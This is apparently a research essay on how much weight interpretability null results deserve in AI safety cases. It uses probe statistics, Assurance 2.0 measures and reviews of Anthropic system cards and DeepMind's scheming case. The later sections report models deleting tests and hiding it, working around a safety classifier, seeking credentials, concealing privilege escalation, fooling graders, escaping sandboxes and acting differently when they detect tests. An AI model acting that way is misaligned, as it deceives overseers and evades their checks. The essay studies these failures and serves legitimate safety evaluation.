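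This correction lowers the ratio most for the most sensitive probes. If there is again an even chance that the probe works on the model, a probe with a sensitivity of 0.95 has an effective sensitivity of 0.50, and its ratio falls from 19 to 1.9. In general, if the probability that a probe does not work on the model is *q*, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / *q*, however sensitive the probe is when it works. A null result can therefore reach a ratio of 10 only if the evaluators are at least 90% sure that the probe works on this model. In AISI's sandbagging game, the blue team in effect set *q* close to 1 for the model Oak when it disregarded the probes that had failed validation.

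The number of planted cases also limits the ratio. Suppose the probe detected concealment in all 14 planted cases. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still about 0.193, because a probe that misses a fraction *m* of cases will get 14 out of 14 with probability (1 − *m*)¹⁴, which stays above 5% until *m* reaches that value. A null result therefore wouldn't prove that concealment is absent, and the ratio may be as low as 0.95 / 0.193, or about 4.9. To lower the bound to 5% and raise the ratio to 19, the evaluators would need 59 planted cases without a miss.

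The upper bound is deliberately cautious. An evaluator who considered every miss rate equally probable beforehand, and averaged over them after seeing 14 successes, would use a miss rate of 1 in 16 and a ratio of about 15. The bound is better for a safety argument because overestimating sensitivity makes the model look safer than it is. When the record includes some misses, the evaluators can calculate the ratio at both ends of the sensitivity interval. For 30 detections in 50 planted cases, the interval of 46% to 72% gives a ratio between 1.8 and 3.4.

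### Evidence that overlaps

Suppose the evaluators run a second concealment probe, also with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and it does not fire either. If the two results are independent, their ratios multiply to 5.6 and the probability of concealment falls to 0.04. If the second probe always gives the same reading as the first, the ratio stays at 2.4.

Independence here means that the second probe still catches 60% of the concealing cases that the first misses. Two probes trained on similar texts will probably fall short, because whatever hides concealment from one is likely to hide it from the other. If the second probe caught only 30% of the cases that the first missed, 28% of concealing cases would get past both (0.40 × 0.70), and the combined ratio would be about 3.2, assuming their false alarms were independent. Evaluators can measure the overlap by running both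 probes on the same planted cases and counting how many of the first probe's misses the second catches.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how much the combined confidence from two lines of evidence depends on whether they remove the same doubts. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and assessing safety cases. They picture the doubts about a claim as an area, and each line of evidence removes part of it. If two independent lines of evidence each give 49% confidence in a claim, the remaining doubt is 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%, and the combined confidence is 74%. If they remove the same doubts, the confidence stays at 49%, and if they remove entirely different doubts, it reaches 98%. The range is narrower for stronger evidence, since two lines at 95% and 90% combine to between 95% and 100%. The assumption of independence therefore matters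 most for weak evidence, which is what interpretability tools usually provide.

An evaluator can also use this reasoning to choose the next test. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) derive the effect of adding evidence *E*₂ to evidence *E*₁ for a claim *C*:

*P*(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) / *P*(*C* | *E*₁) = *P*(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / *P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁).

A new result raises confidence in a claim most when it would be likely if the claim were true but surprising given the first result alone. After one probe gives a null result, another null result from a similar probe is unsurprising and adds little. An experiment in which the user sees every deletion would be more informative, because it does not depend on whether anyone can detect concealment in the activations.

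Evidence from a tool can also overlap with the transcript, which the evaluators have usually read first. Suppose that a careful reader would notice half of all concealing cases, and that the probe catches all of those plus a fifth of the rest. The probe's overall sensitivity is 0.60, but its sensitivity on the cases the reader would miss is only 0.20. If the reader has found no sign of concealment, the second figure applies, and the ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or 1.2, instead of 2.4.

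### Causes that nobody listed

Evidence against A does not necessarily favor B over other causes. Suppose that before using the probe, the evaluators gave A a probability of 0.20, B 0.50, and all the causes they had not thought of a combined 0.30. The probe has a sensitivity of 0.95, and a null result is as likely under the unlisted causes as under B. After a null result, the probability of A falls to 0.01, B rises to 0.62, and the unlisted causes rise to 0.37. The ratio of B to the unlisted causes stays at 5 to 3 because the probe does not distinguish between them.

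Some of the unlisted causes may contradict the claim that the model does not knowingly deceive its users. For example, the model might be making unfinished work look finished, which is deceptive but might not resemble anything in the probe's training data. If half of the probability assigned to unlisted causes belonged to deceptive ones like this, the probability that the claim is false would have been 0.35 before the probe and would be 0.20 after it. Even a probe that never missed concealment would only lower it to 0.19. Beyond a certain point, improving the list of hypotheses is therefore more useful than improving the probe.

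An argument by elimination therefore needs the side-claim that the list of causes is complete. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires separate evidence for this side-claim, similar to the hazard analysis that engineers carry out for a physical system. In a later report, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence that the listed hazards are under control by confidence that the list is complete, so 90% and 85% give 76.5% confidence in the safety claim. They compare this with an earlier method in which confidence in the list could fall to 0.01% and still leave 86.4% confidence that the system was safe. There is no established hazard analysis for a language model's motives, so evaluators will seldom have good grounds for high confidence that their list is complete.

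### When a null result supports "no important effect"

In 1995 Douglas Altman and Martin Bland published a paper titled *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. *Replication of null results* calls the phrase a mantra in statistics and medicine and explains it through statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of an assumed size. A study with 80% power will miss such an effect 20% of the time, and a study with less power will miss it more often.

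Power plays the same role in a study as sensitivity does in a probe. At the usual 5% significance level, a non-significant result from a study with 80% power is 4.75 times (0.95 / 0.20) as likely if there is no effect as if there is an effect of the assumed size. A null result from a sensitive search is therefore evidence of absence, and its strength depends on the power. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is too strong if taken literally.

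Researchers often skip that calculation. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 278 claims about non-significant results in article abstracts and classified 63% as claiming no effect. Only 26% made the formally correct statement that there was no statistically significant difference. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* recalculated 43 null results that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015. On average they strongly supported the hypothesis of no effect, but the strength of support varied greatly, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence.

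*A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* applies a simple cutoff to Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios averaged over the possible sizes of an effect. It counts data that favour no effect by more than 3 to 1 as evidence of absence, and data with a ratio close to 1 as absence of evidence. By that standard, the probe with a sensitivity of 0.95 provides evidence of absence, the one with a sensitivity of 0.60 falls short, and the one with a sensitivity of 0.10 provides almost no evidence either way. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a probe needs a sensitivity of at least 0.68 to reach a ratio of 3. The cutoff is a convention, and a claim about severe harm might need a much higher ratio.

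Equivalence testing is the usual method for an effect that has a size, such as the change in deletions when the evaluators steer the model. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) lists it among the ways to show that no meaningful effect exists. Ordinary *p*-values cannot show this because they can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the effect. If the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin, they can claim that there is no important effect, with at most a 5% chance of error if the true effect is as large as the margin.

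The steering experiment fails this test. The rates under the concealment direction and the random one differed by 0.25 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about −1.4 to 1.9 points. If the margin is 1 point, a third of the baseline rate, the interval extends beyond it on both sides, so the experiment does not establish whether the concealment direction matters. If the true rate were 2% in both conditions, the evaluators would need about 3,400 runs in each to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1 point.

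The margin has to come from the safety claim. If the claim is that the model never knowingly deceives its users, no margin is acceptable because any amount of concealment matters, so an equivalence test cannot support it. Such a test could support the claim that concealment causes fewer than one deletion in 100 runs, but only if we also assume that the steering vector affects concealment, since a vector with no effect on concealment would pass too.

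Detectors allow a similar calculation. The model's motives may have varied between runs, with concealment explaining only some of the deletions. Suppose the probe detects 60% of concealing runs and its misses are independent across runs. If a fraction *c* of deletions involved concealment, the probability that the probe would stay below its threshold in all 12 is at most (1 − 0.6*c*)¹². That probability remains above 5% until *c* reaches 0.37, so twelve null readings are compatible with concealment in more than a third of the deletions.

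### Confirmation measures in Assurance 2.0

Engineers who assess safety cases have their own way of expressing the weight of evidence. In Assurance 2.0, an author must show that evidence distinguishes a claim from its negation, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the counterclaim. The obvious measure of support, the probability of the claim given the evidence, *P*(*C* | *E*), does not show this, because it may be high only because the claim was already probable. Confirmation measures remove that effect. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several, including these:

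- Eells's measure is the rise in confidence, *P*(*C* | *E*) − *P*(*C*).
- Good's measure, which goes back to the codebreaking work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the Second World War, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)].
- Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure divides the difference between those two likelihoods by their sum, so it runs from −1 to 1, with zero for evidence that favours neither side.

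In the running example, *C* is the claim that the model was not concealing anything and *E* is the null result:

| Sensitivity | Confidence in the claim afterwards | Eells | Good (base 10) | Kemeny and Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Confidence in the claim is above 80% in every row, but the confirmation measures fall almost to zero in the last. The measures sometimes rank weaker evidence differently. Good's measure and Kemeny and Oppenheim's have the advantage that people who disagree about the prior probability can still agree on the result.

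A software example from Bloomfield and Rushby shows that confidence in a claim can be high even when the evidence for it has little weight. They model a program that passes its tests with a poor test oracle (the means of deciding whether an output is correct). After a pass, the probability that the program is correct is 99.49%. But an incorrect program would also pass 33% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3, and most of the confidence predates the tests. If the developers first make sure that the specification is testable, which makes a good oracle more likely, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that they made up the probabilities and that the relationships between them are what matter.

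Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper describes a case similar to using a probe borrowed from another model. An author wants to show that a test oracle is sound and offers extensive validation of it on the previous version of the system. The requirements have changed slightly since then, and the validation provides no evidence about how the oracle handles the changed ones. Without further information, they set the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure at zero and conclude that the evidence has no value. This is stricter than the even chance assumed earlier, which still left the null result with a ratio of 1.4. On the strict view, the burden of proof is on the author, and evidence from another model counts for nothing until the author gives a reason to think it carries over.

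The weight a result deserves also depends on the claim it is used to support. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", and recommend assessing evidence against the useful one. Evaluators can be certain that "the probe did not fire in these 12 runs", but that is useless by itself. The useful claim is that "the model was not concealing its failure", which is uncertain. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of American bombers that returned from combat in the Second World War with more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engines (1.11). The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the areas with fewer holes, because aircraft hit there were less likely to return. The 12 deletion runs may have a similar bias. If the model sometimes weakened a test instead of deleting it, the evaluators may never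 have counted the runs in which it hid its failure best.

Evidence can support a combined claim without supporting every part of it. Learning that a playing card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red stays at 1 in 2. Similarly, the active "test cleanup" feature may support the claim that the model was tidying up and had no wish to hide anything, without supporting the part the safety case needs, that the model had no wish to hide anything. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that evidence for a combined claim must support each of its parts.

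They advise assessors to make qualitative judgements, such as low, medium or high, and to sharpen these by trying out different numbers. They do not want assessors to apply a numerical threshold mechanically.

### How reviewers weighed the evidence in DeepMind's case

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two of the six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case followed this advice in April 2026. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They considered whether the tasks were a reasonable measure of the ability in question (proxy validity), whether the model did badly on them (benchmark performance), and how far failure on them showed inability in deployment (transfer). They chose among five grades: strong, moderate or weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and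 disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a fair test of the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

The reviewers thus found moderate support for narrow claims about what the model did on these tasks, but weak support for the claims about deployment on which the safety case relied. They reached this view because the results had other possible explanations. Most of the evidence came from two of the five stealth tests, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. A model that was simply bad at planning would also be expected to fail a third test, a long strategic task. The model might also do better in deployment, with tools, permissions and other software around it.

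Nine of the 11 situational-awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model has to realise that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each failure favoured inability by a ratio of, for illustration, 1.5, then 11 independent failures would give a combined ratio of 86, but three would give 3.4.

The tests recorded what the model did, so they could not distinguish a model that lacked situational awareness from one that had it but did not act on it. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not used interpretability methods to examine the model's internal states. Such methods would have addressed whether the model had situational awareness, but a null result from them would have needed the same scrutiny as the behavioural tests.

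### The case for and against stating numbers

The reviewers decided not to report likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the overlapping pieces of evidence were not independent. Precise arithmetic also would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment. Even without numbers, the two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they said that its outputs "were not directly useful". The remark carries some weight because Robin Bloomfield, who helped to create Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the paper.

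Experience in other fields gives more reason for caution. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, engineers had serious qualitative worries about the seals at low temperatures, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss a study by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods of quantifying confidence in safety arguments and found that all of them could produce implausible results.

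The formula used to combine confidence estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Barrett and colleagues estimated confidence in the three stages of their hypothetical response to a cyberattack at 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these gives 22% confidence in the overall claim, while a more conservative rule, which adds up the doubts, gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that multiplication was exact in this case, because each estimate already assumed that the earlier stages had succeeded. Barrett and colleagues also had language models act as a panel of experts to make the estimates more reproducible, though reproducible estimates can still be wrong.

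Describing the strength of evidence in words can also cause problems. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that decision-makers before the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the disaster. On a smaller scale, the DeepMind review's appendix on weighing evidence describes two of the stealth tests as weak evidence for DeepMind's claim, since rival explanations predicted the results almost as well, but its appendix of counter-arguments treats the same tests as weak evidence *against* the claim. The first description implies a likelihood ratio slightly above 1 and the second a ratio slightly below 1, so a reviewer who had to write down a number would have had to choose between them.

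Some formats fall between a grade and a single probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one that counts how many of the identified defeaters the author has resolved, so 5|7 means five out of seven. The count is easy to check, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses separate numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This format can distinguish a claim with strong evidence on both sides from one with hardly any evidence, even when a single probability would be 50% for both.

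The reviewers' reasons are convincing for the evidence they had, but they apply less strongly to a probe. Evaluators can measure a probe's sensitivity and false-alarm rate on planted cases and count how often two probes miss the same ones, so the likelihoods rest partly on measurement. Applying those measurements to the model under investigation still requires judgement, and combining everything into a single figure would hide this weakest part of the reasoning. Evaluators can avoid this by calculating the likelihood ratio under different assumptions about how well the measurements apply to that model.

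For the coding model, the ratio is between 1.8 and 3.4 if the probe works as it did on the 50 planted cases, and 1 if it does not work on this model at all. "Weak confirmation" would be a fair description of the whole range, but reporting the numbers also shows what further evidence would help. More planted cases could narrow the upper part of the range, but only evidence that the probe works on this model could exclude a ratio of 1. Readers who disagree about the prior can also use the numbers to work out how their conclusion would differ. At a ratio of 2.4, someone who began with a probability of 0.50 for concealment would still put it at 0.30 after the null result.

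## How developers and reviewers have used such evidence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a real case similar to that of the invented coding model. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was asked to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a test that had previously passed. The model deleted the file containing that test, on the grounds that deletion did not count as modification and that the file was outdated and no longer needed. It then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion.

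Anthropic examined the episode with an SAE and an activation verbalizer. The verbalizer was an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had trained to describe individual activations in words. Just after the deletion, its descriptions mentioned worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Descriptions at about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, although the model never mentioned grading in its text. During the deletion, an SAE feature for self-aware rule breaking was active, but no feature for awareness of a grader was active.

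Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because grading came up at so many tokens, and it suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. Anthropic may be right, but the system prompt said that most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so anyone reading the transcript would expect the model to have grading in mind. The readings also come from one prompt and one verbalizer, so they do little to confirm each other. Anthropic did not test whether the unspoken reasoning about a grader affected what the model did, so the model may have deleted the file for the reason it gave even if it was also thinking about a grader.

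### What the model knew when it broke a rule

Anthropic used the same tools on several other episodes, again from early versions of Mythos Preview:

| What the model did | What the tools showed | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Searched a running program's memory for credentials it lacked | Features for security risk and unsafe code, and descriptions of extracting secrets | The model recognised the risk, but there was no clear evidence that it knew the action was wrong |
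| Worked around a safety classifier that had blocked a dangerous permissions flag | Features for evasion and secrecy, but descriptions that called the workaround legitimate | The model registered that it was getting around a check, but not that this was wrong |
| Gained forbidden privileges with code that then disabled itself | Features for manipulation and concealment, and the description "cleanup to avoid detection" | The model represented its action as a violation and then obscured it |
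| Saw an answer it had instructions not to read, and submitted it | No concerning features during the search, then features for cheating and avoiding suspicion | The model found the answer by accident and then hid that it had seen it |
| Used macros against instructions, and added an unused variable stating that it had not | Descriptions of signalling compliance to a checker | The model appeared to be trying to fool a grader |

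In the permissions-flag episode, the two tools seemed to conflict. The features suggested concealment, although nothing in the model's text referred to it, while the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model saw nothing wrong with what it was doing. Anthropic reconciled them by interpreting the features narrowly. However, a model that knew the workaround was wrong and was talking itself into it could have produced the same readings. When the classifier blocked the workaround too, the model stopped and wrote a clean script, which is consistent with either explanation. In the leaked-answer episode, by contrast, Anthropic interpreted the model's self-justification as a somewhat disingenuous excuse, because a feature for rationalising theft was active. It reports no experiment in either episode that would distinguish an honest belief from a rationalisation.

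The self-disabling code again raises the question of hypotheses A and B. The model wrote in a comment that removing the code would keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic calls technically plausible. The evidence for concealment is still fairly strong, because the model had described its approach as "sneaky" and features for manipulation and concealment were active as it wrote and removed the code. But the word "sneaky" was in the transcript, so a careful reader would have become suspicious without interpretability tools.

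In the leaked-answer case, Anthropic also drew a conclusion from a null result. The model had written a database query that was too broad, and the forbidden answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active while it wrote the query, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the mistake was genuine. Yet when the SAE gave no sign that the model was aware of a grader in the test-deletion episode, Anthropic attributed this to the limits of the SAE. The difference is partly justified, because features for cheating became active later in the leaked-answer transcript. The SAE could therefore evidently represent cheating in that setting, whereas Anthropic had no such sign that it could represent a grader. But planning to find the answer by apparent accident might not activate the same features as using an answer already seen. The model was also debugging an unrelated problem when it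 wrote the query, which supports the innocent explanation independently of the SAE.

These episodes don't show how common such states are, because Anthropic selected them for being concerning. One of its searches monitored a list of SAE features during training and flagged a transcript if a feature's strongest activation exceeded 99% of those in a reference set. A language model then sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting cases, such as a deception feature that was active because the model was reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups. Exceeding a threshold is weak evidence on its own, because if a pipeline checked 50 independent features this way, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The weight of a flagged case therefore depends on the later review, for which Anthropic gives no error rate.

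One flagged case shows how a feature's label can mislead. The task required the model to delete some files, but a bug in the training scenario had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this workaround. The workaround was valid and bypassed only a restriction that the bug had created. Anthropic still worried that training on the episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral.

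The system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 contains a stronger claim. In its summary, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it does so. For Mythos Preview, the company had reported "some degree of awareness" that an action was unsafe or broke a rule, and in the search for credentials, the model seemed to recognise that the action was risky but perhaps not that it was wrong. The analyses of Mythos 5 may have justified the stronger wording. But calling the model "aware" is a stronger claim than saying a feature was active, and a reader of the summary cannot tell which kind of awareness Anthropic found. Because the finding counts against the model, overstating it would make the model look worse than it is.

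### Where interventions found a cause, and where they did not

The best causal evidence in the Mythos Preview card concerns destructive actions, such as deleting files the user did not ask to delete or changing a live database in response to a question. Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before the destructive action and had an early version of the model continue them repeatedly. Anthropic then steered the model with vectors for emotions and character traits. Vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration or paranoia, and for traits such as "perfectionist" or "cautious", had the opposite effect.

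Anthropic measured each effect as the difference between steering towards a vector and steering away from it, which cancels out any general disturbance that a push in either direction would cause. It found the same pattern without steering, as the vectors for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar sessions. Together, these results are good evidence that the representations influence how often the model acts destructively. They are weaker evidence about what motivates those actions. Anthropic only suspects that the pattern arises because positive emotion pushes the model to act at once and negative emotion makes it stop and think.

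Another experiment makes any single steering result harder to interpret. In the session where the model searched for credentials, Anthropic found that either suppressing or amplifying the feature for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching. When the feature was suppressed, the model never considered searching the program's memory and continued by ordinary means. When it was moderately amplified, the model described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the forbidden action and its badness, so low activation can lead the model to consider the action and higher activation can trigger a refusal.

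If Anthropic had only compared amplifying the feature with suppressing it, it might have seen little difference and concluded that the feature had no effect. In the invented study, the evaluators only suppressed the concealment direction. They would learn more by also amplifying it and reading what the model did when it didn't delete the test than by counting deletions again.

Anthropic was least successful in explaining how training had changed the model's behaviour. It cut transcripts off just before misaligned actions and had both the final model and the original pretrained model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common in the final model, while deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. The comparison is rough, because the earlier part of each transcript may have contained subtle misbehaviour for the pretrained model to imitate. The investigators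 then struggled to identify the internal representations responsible for these changes. The causal effects of individual features often changed during training, so a feature could become more active without having more influence. They also found no clear relationship between how strongly a feature affected behaviour and how much its activity had shifted.

In some cases, the investigators had more success with a much simpler method, searching the training data for phrases and commands typical of the bad behaviour. They found examples that had directly rewarded it, and concluded that specific training data might explain at least some of the change better than a general mechanism in the model. Their report is more useful than a bare statement that they found no mechanism, because it includes what they tried, why it failed and what they found by other means. The training examples do not rule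 out a general mechanism, since rewarding one kind of cheating can also produce a broader disposition to cheat, which a search for matching phrases would not reveal.

### Evaluation awareness from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's main use of interpretability has been to find out whether models recognise its tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed audit scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, then applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies, where the model often stores information about what it will write. Anthropic used a language model to judge whether the verbalizer's descriptions suggested awareness of a test.

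It found no sign of awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 83.0% of the model's turns. It found awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6%, and the remaining 9.4% were ambiguous. In one scenario, a customer of a fictional credit union asked to add a beneficiary and made remarks that suggested suicidal thoughts. The model gently offered crisis resources, and its written reasoning treated the customer as a real person in distress, but the verbalizer's output described an AI safety test.

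As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company and found unspoken awareness in only seven, or 0.3%. This shows that the verbalizer does not describe everything as a test. But coding sessions are much less dramatic than audits, and Anthropic acknowledges that false detections could be more common in high-stakes conversations. A better control would use real conversations about shutdown, crime or suicide. Without it, some of the 7.6% may reflect the drama of the scenario rather than the model's recognition of a test. Counting all the ambiguous turns would raise the 7.6% to 17%.

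Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. It gained confidence from cases that both tools clearly flagged, and took its four published examples from them. Some overlap would be expected by chance. If the verbalizer flagged 7% of turns, the probe flagged 5%, and the two were unrelated, both would flag about 3.5 turns in every 1,000. The selected examples cannot show whether the actual overlap was larger than chance would produce.

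To measure whether awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed three directions in an early version of the model: one for recognising a test, one for sensitivity to monitoring, and one for behaving differently when observed. As a strict control, it used directions constructed in the same way from pairs of sentences unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. It set the strength of suppression at roughly the highest level that did not make the model's output degenerate.

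The largest change was that the model cooperated more with misuse. Scores for deception rose slightly, but only through small changes in the graders' ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Most effects of the control directions were small or not statistically significant. So awareness of being tested seems to have made the model behave somewhat better. Even with that awareness suppressed, though, it showed misaligned behaviour less often than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

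The same kind of experiment was less reassuring for Claude Opus 4.7. According to allthings.how, suppressing the model's representations of evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not fully resolved the finding before release. The website also reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of the alignment assessment, and that Mythos Preview pointed out open questions about evaluation awareness and more limited evidence from internal use than for some earlier models.

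If that account is accurate, the experiment can reveal a change in deception in at least one Claude model, so the small change in Mythos Preview is slightly better evidence than it was before. But it would be inconsistent to count a small change as support for a safety argument while treating a large one only as a reason for more research.

By the time of Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, Anthropic had a broader measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the interpretability readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts. This figure is not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts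 single turns and does not require any effect on the model's choices.

cheema objects that Anthropic discloses too little about how common the awareness is and hardly estimates how it changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The scoring method adds to the problem. A judge who sees a reading about tests next to a cautious choice can infer that the first caused the second, but this is the kind of inference for which activation-reading tools gave no advantage over the transcript in the CHIVE experiments. The 43% is therefore the share of transcripts in which the judge saw a link, and the share in which awareness changed the outcome could be much lower or higher.

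This affects how to read the model's best safety result. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The model may have become more respectful of limits, or it may have become better at recognising the test. Figures for two other models help to choose between these explanations:

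| Model | Audit transcripts with an awareness score of 6 or more | Scenarios in which it used material outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score but very different escape rates, so awareness as Anthropic measures it is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The comparison is only suggestive, because the awareness scores come from the behavioural audits, and the models may recognise the sandbox test more often or less often than they recognise the audits.

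Help Net Security reports that the outputs of both versions of the new model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, included stated suspicions of being in an evaluation more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. It still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research.

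### From the system card to the risk argument

Interpretability has had a small and changing role in Anthropic's risk reports. In an earlier sabotage risk report, the company put "exploratory" interpretability investigations under its third claim, that the model was unable to undermine the alignment assessment, along with tests of sabotage ability and audits of model organisms. Interpretability results fit that claim less well than the tests and audits do. If evaluators find no sign in the activations that a model is trying to undermine an assessment, that is some evidence that it did not try, but hardly any that it could not have succeeded.

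Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview uses interpretability in two places. In one, the company considers whether an earlier model, up to the level of Claude Opus 4.6, could be coherently misaligned but behave well for months to avoid being caught. Anthropic finds this very unlikely, mainly because such models are poor at acting covertly and would probably have made mistakes. It then says it is "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of white-box investigation on recent models.

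The phrase adds very little to the argument. Anthropic names no particular finding there, and the reassurance concerns a possibility that it had already judged very unlikely. If it had put the probability at 1%, a null result with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, the value for a fairly sensitive probe with an even chance of working on the model, would lower it to about 0.7%. The conclusion about Mythos Preview also depends on the further assumption that a similar training process produces a similar model. Anthropic gave that assumption less weight than before because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than Opus 4.6.

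The steering experiment on evaluation awareness matters more, and Anthropic's description of it changes between the system card and the conclusion of the risk update:

| Where | How Anthropic describes the result |
|---|---|
| System card, detailed results | More cooperation with misuse, and modest increases in cooperation with harmful system prompts and in deception |
| System card, opening summary of the experiment | Modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking |
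| Risk update, section on evaluation awareness | Some evidence against misalignment that appears only in realistic situations, but no direct evidence that the method would detect it |
| Risk update, overall assessment | No increase in "risk-relevant behavior" |

The last description is partly defensible, because the risk update excludes deliberate misuse by people and so doesn't cover greater cooperation with misuse. But it does cover deception, and the detailed results include a small increase in it. The overall assessment also omits the earlier warning that the method might not detect hidden misalignment.

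The risk update quotes the system card's summary of the experiment but omits another qualification. The quotation begins just after the sentence in which Anthropic says that it used a previous version of the model, so readers could assume that the result applies to the released model. Anthropic does disclose in the update that it did not use steering in its most realistic audits, in which the model worked with real tools and sometimes with copies of the company's code. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested might have revealed the most about real use in those audits.

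Anthropic's main answer to evaluation awareness is evidence from monitored use inside the company. It uses steering for extreme or adversarial situations that seldom arise there. Its overall assessment also gives three possible explanations for the lack of evidence for dangerous goals: the model may have no such goals, it may have hidden them, or the assessment may have failed to bring them out. Anthropic considers hiding unlikely because of its tests of the model's covert abilities, and it relies on evidence from real use to argue against the third explanation. This is a sound way to handle a null result because it states the rival explanations and gives a separate reason for doubting each.

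Anthropic concludes with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the harmful courses of action the company considered. It then assesses six routes to serious harm and counts the model's likely lack of propensity as a "moderate" mitigating factor in all six. For one route, an unauthorised copy of the model running inside the company, that grade covers only harmful use of the copy. Anthropic grades the lack of propensity to create such a copy as "weak", because a model might set one up merely to get around a limit on its permissions. Anthropic's summary grades no mitigating factor above moderate and describes the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

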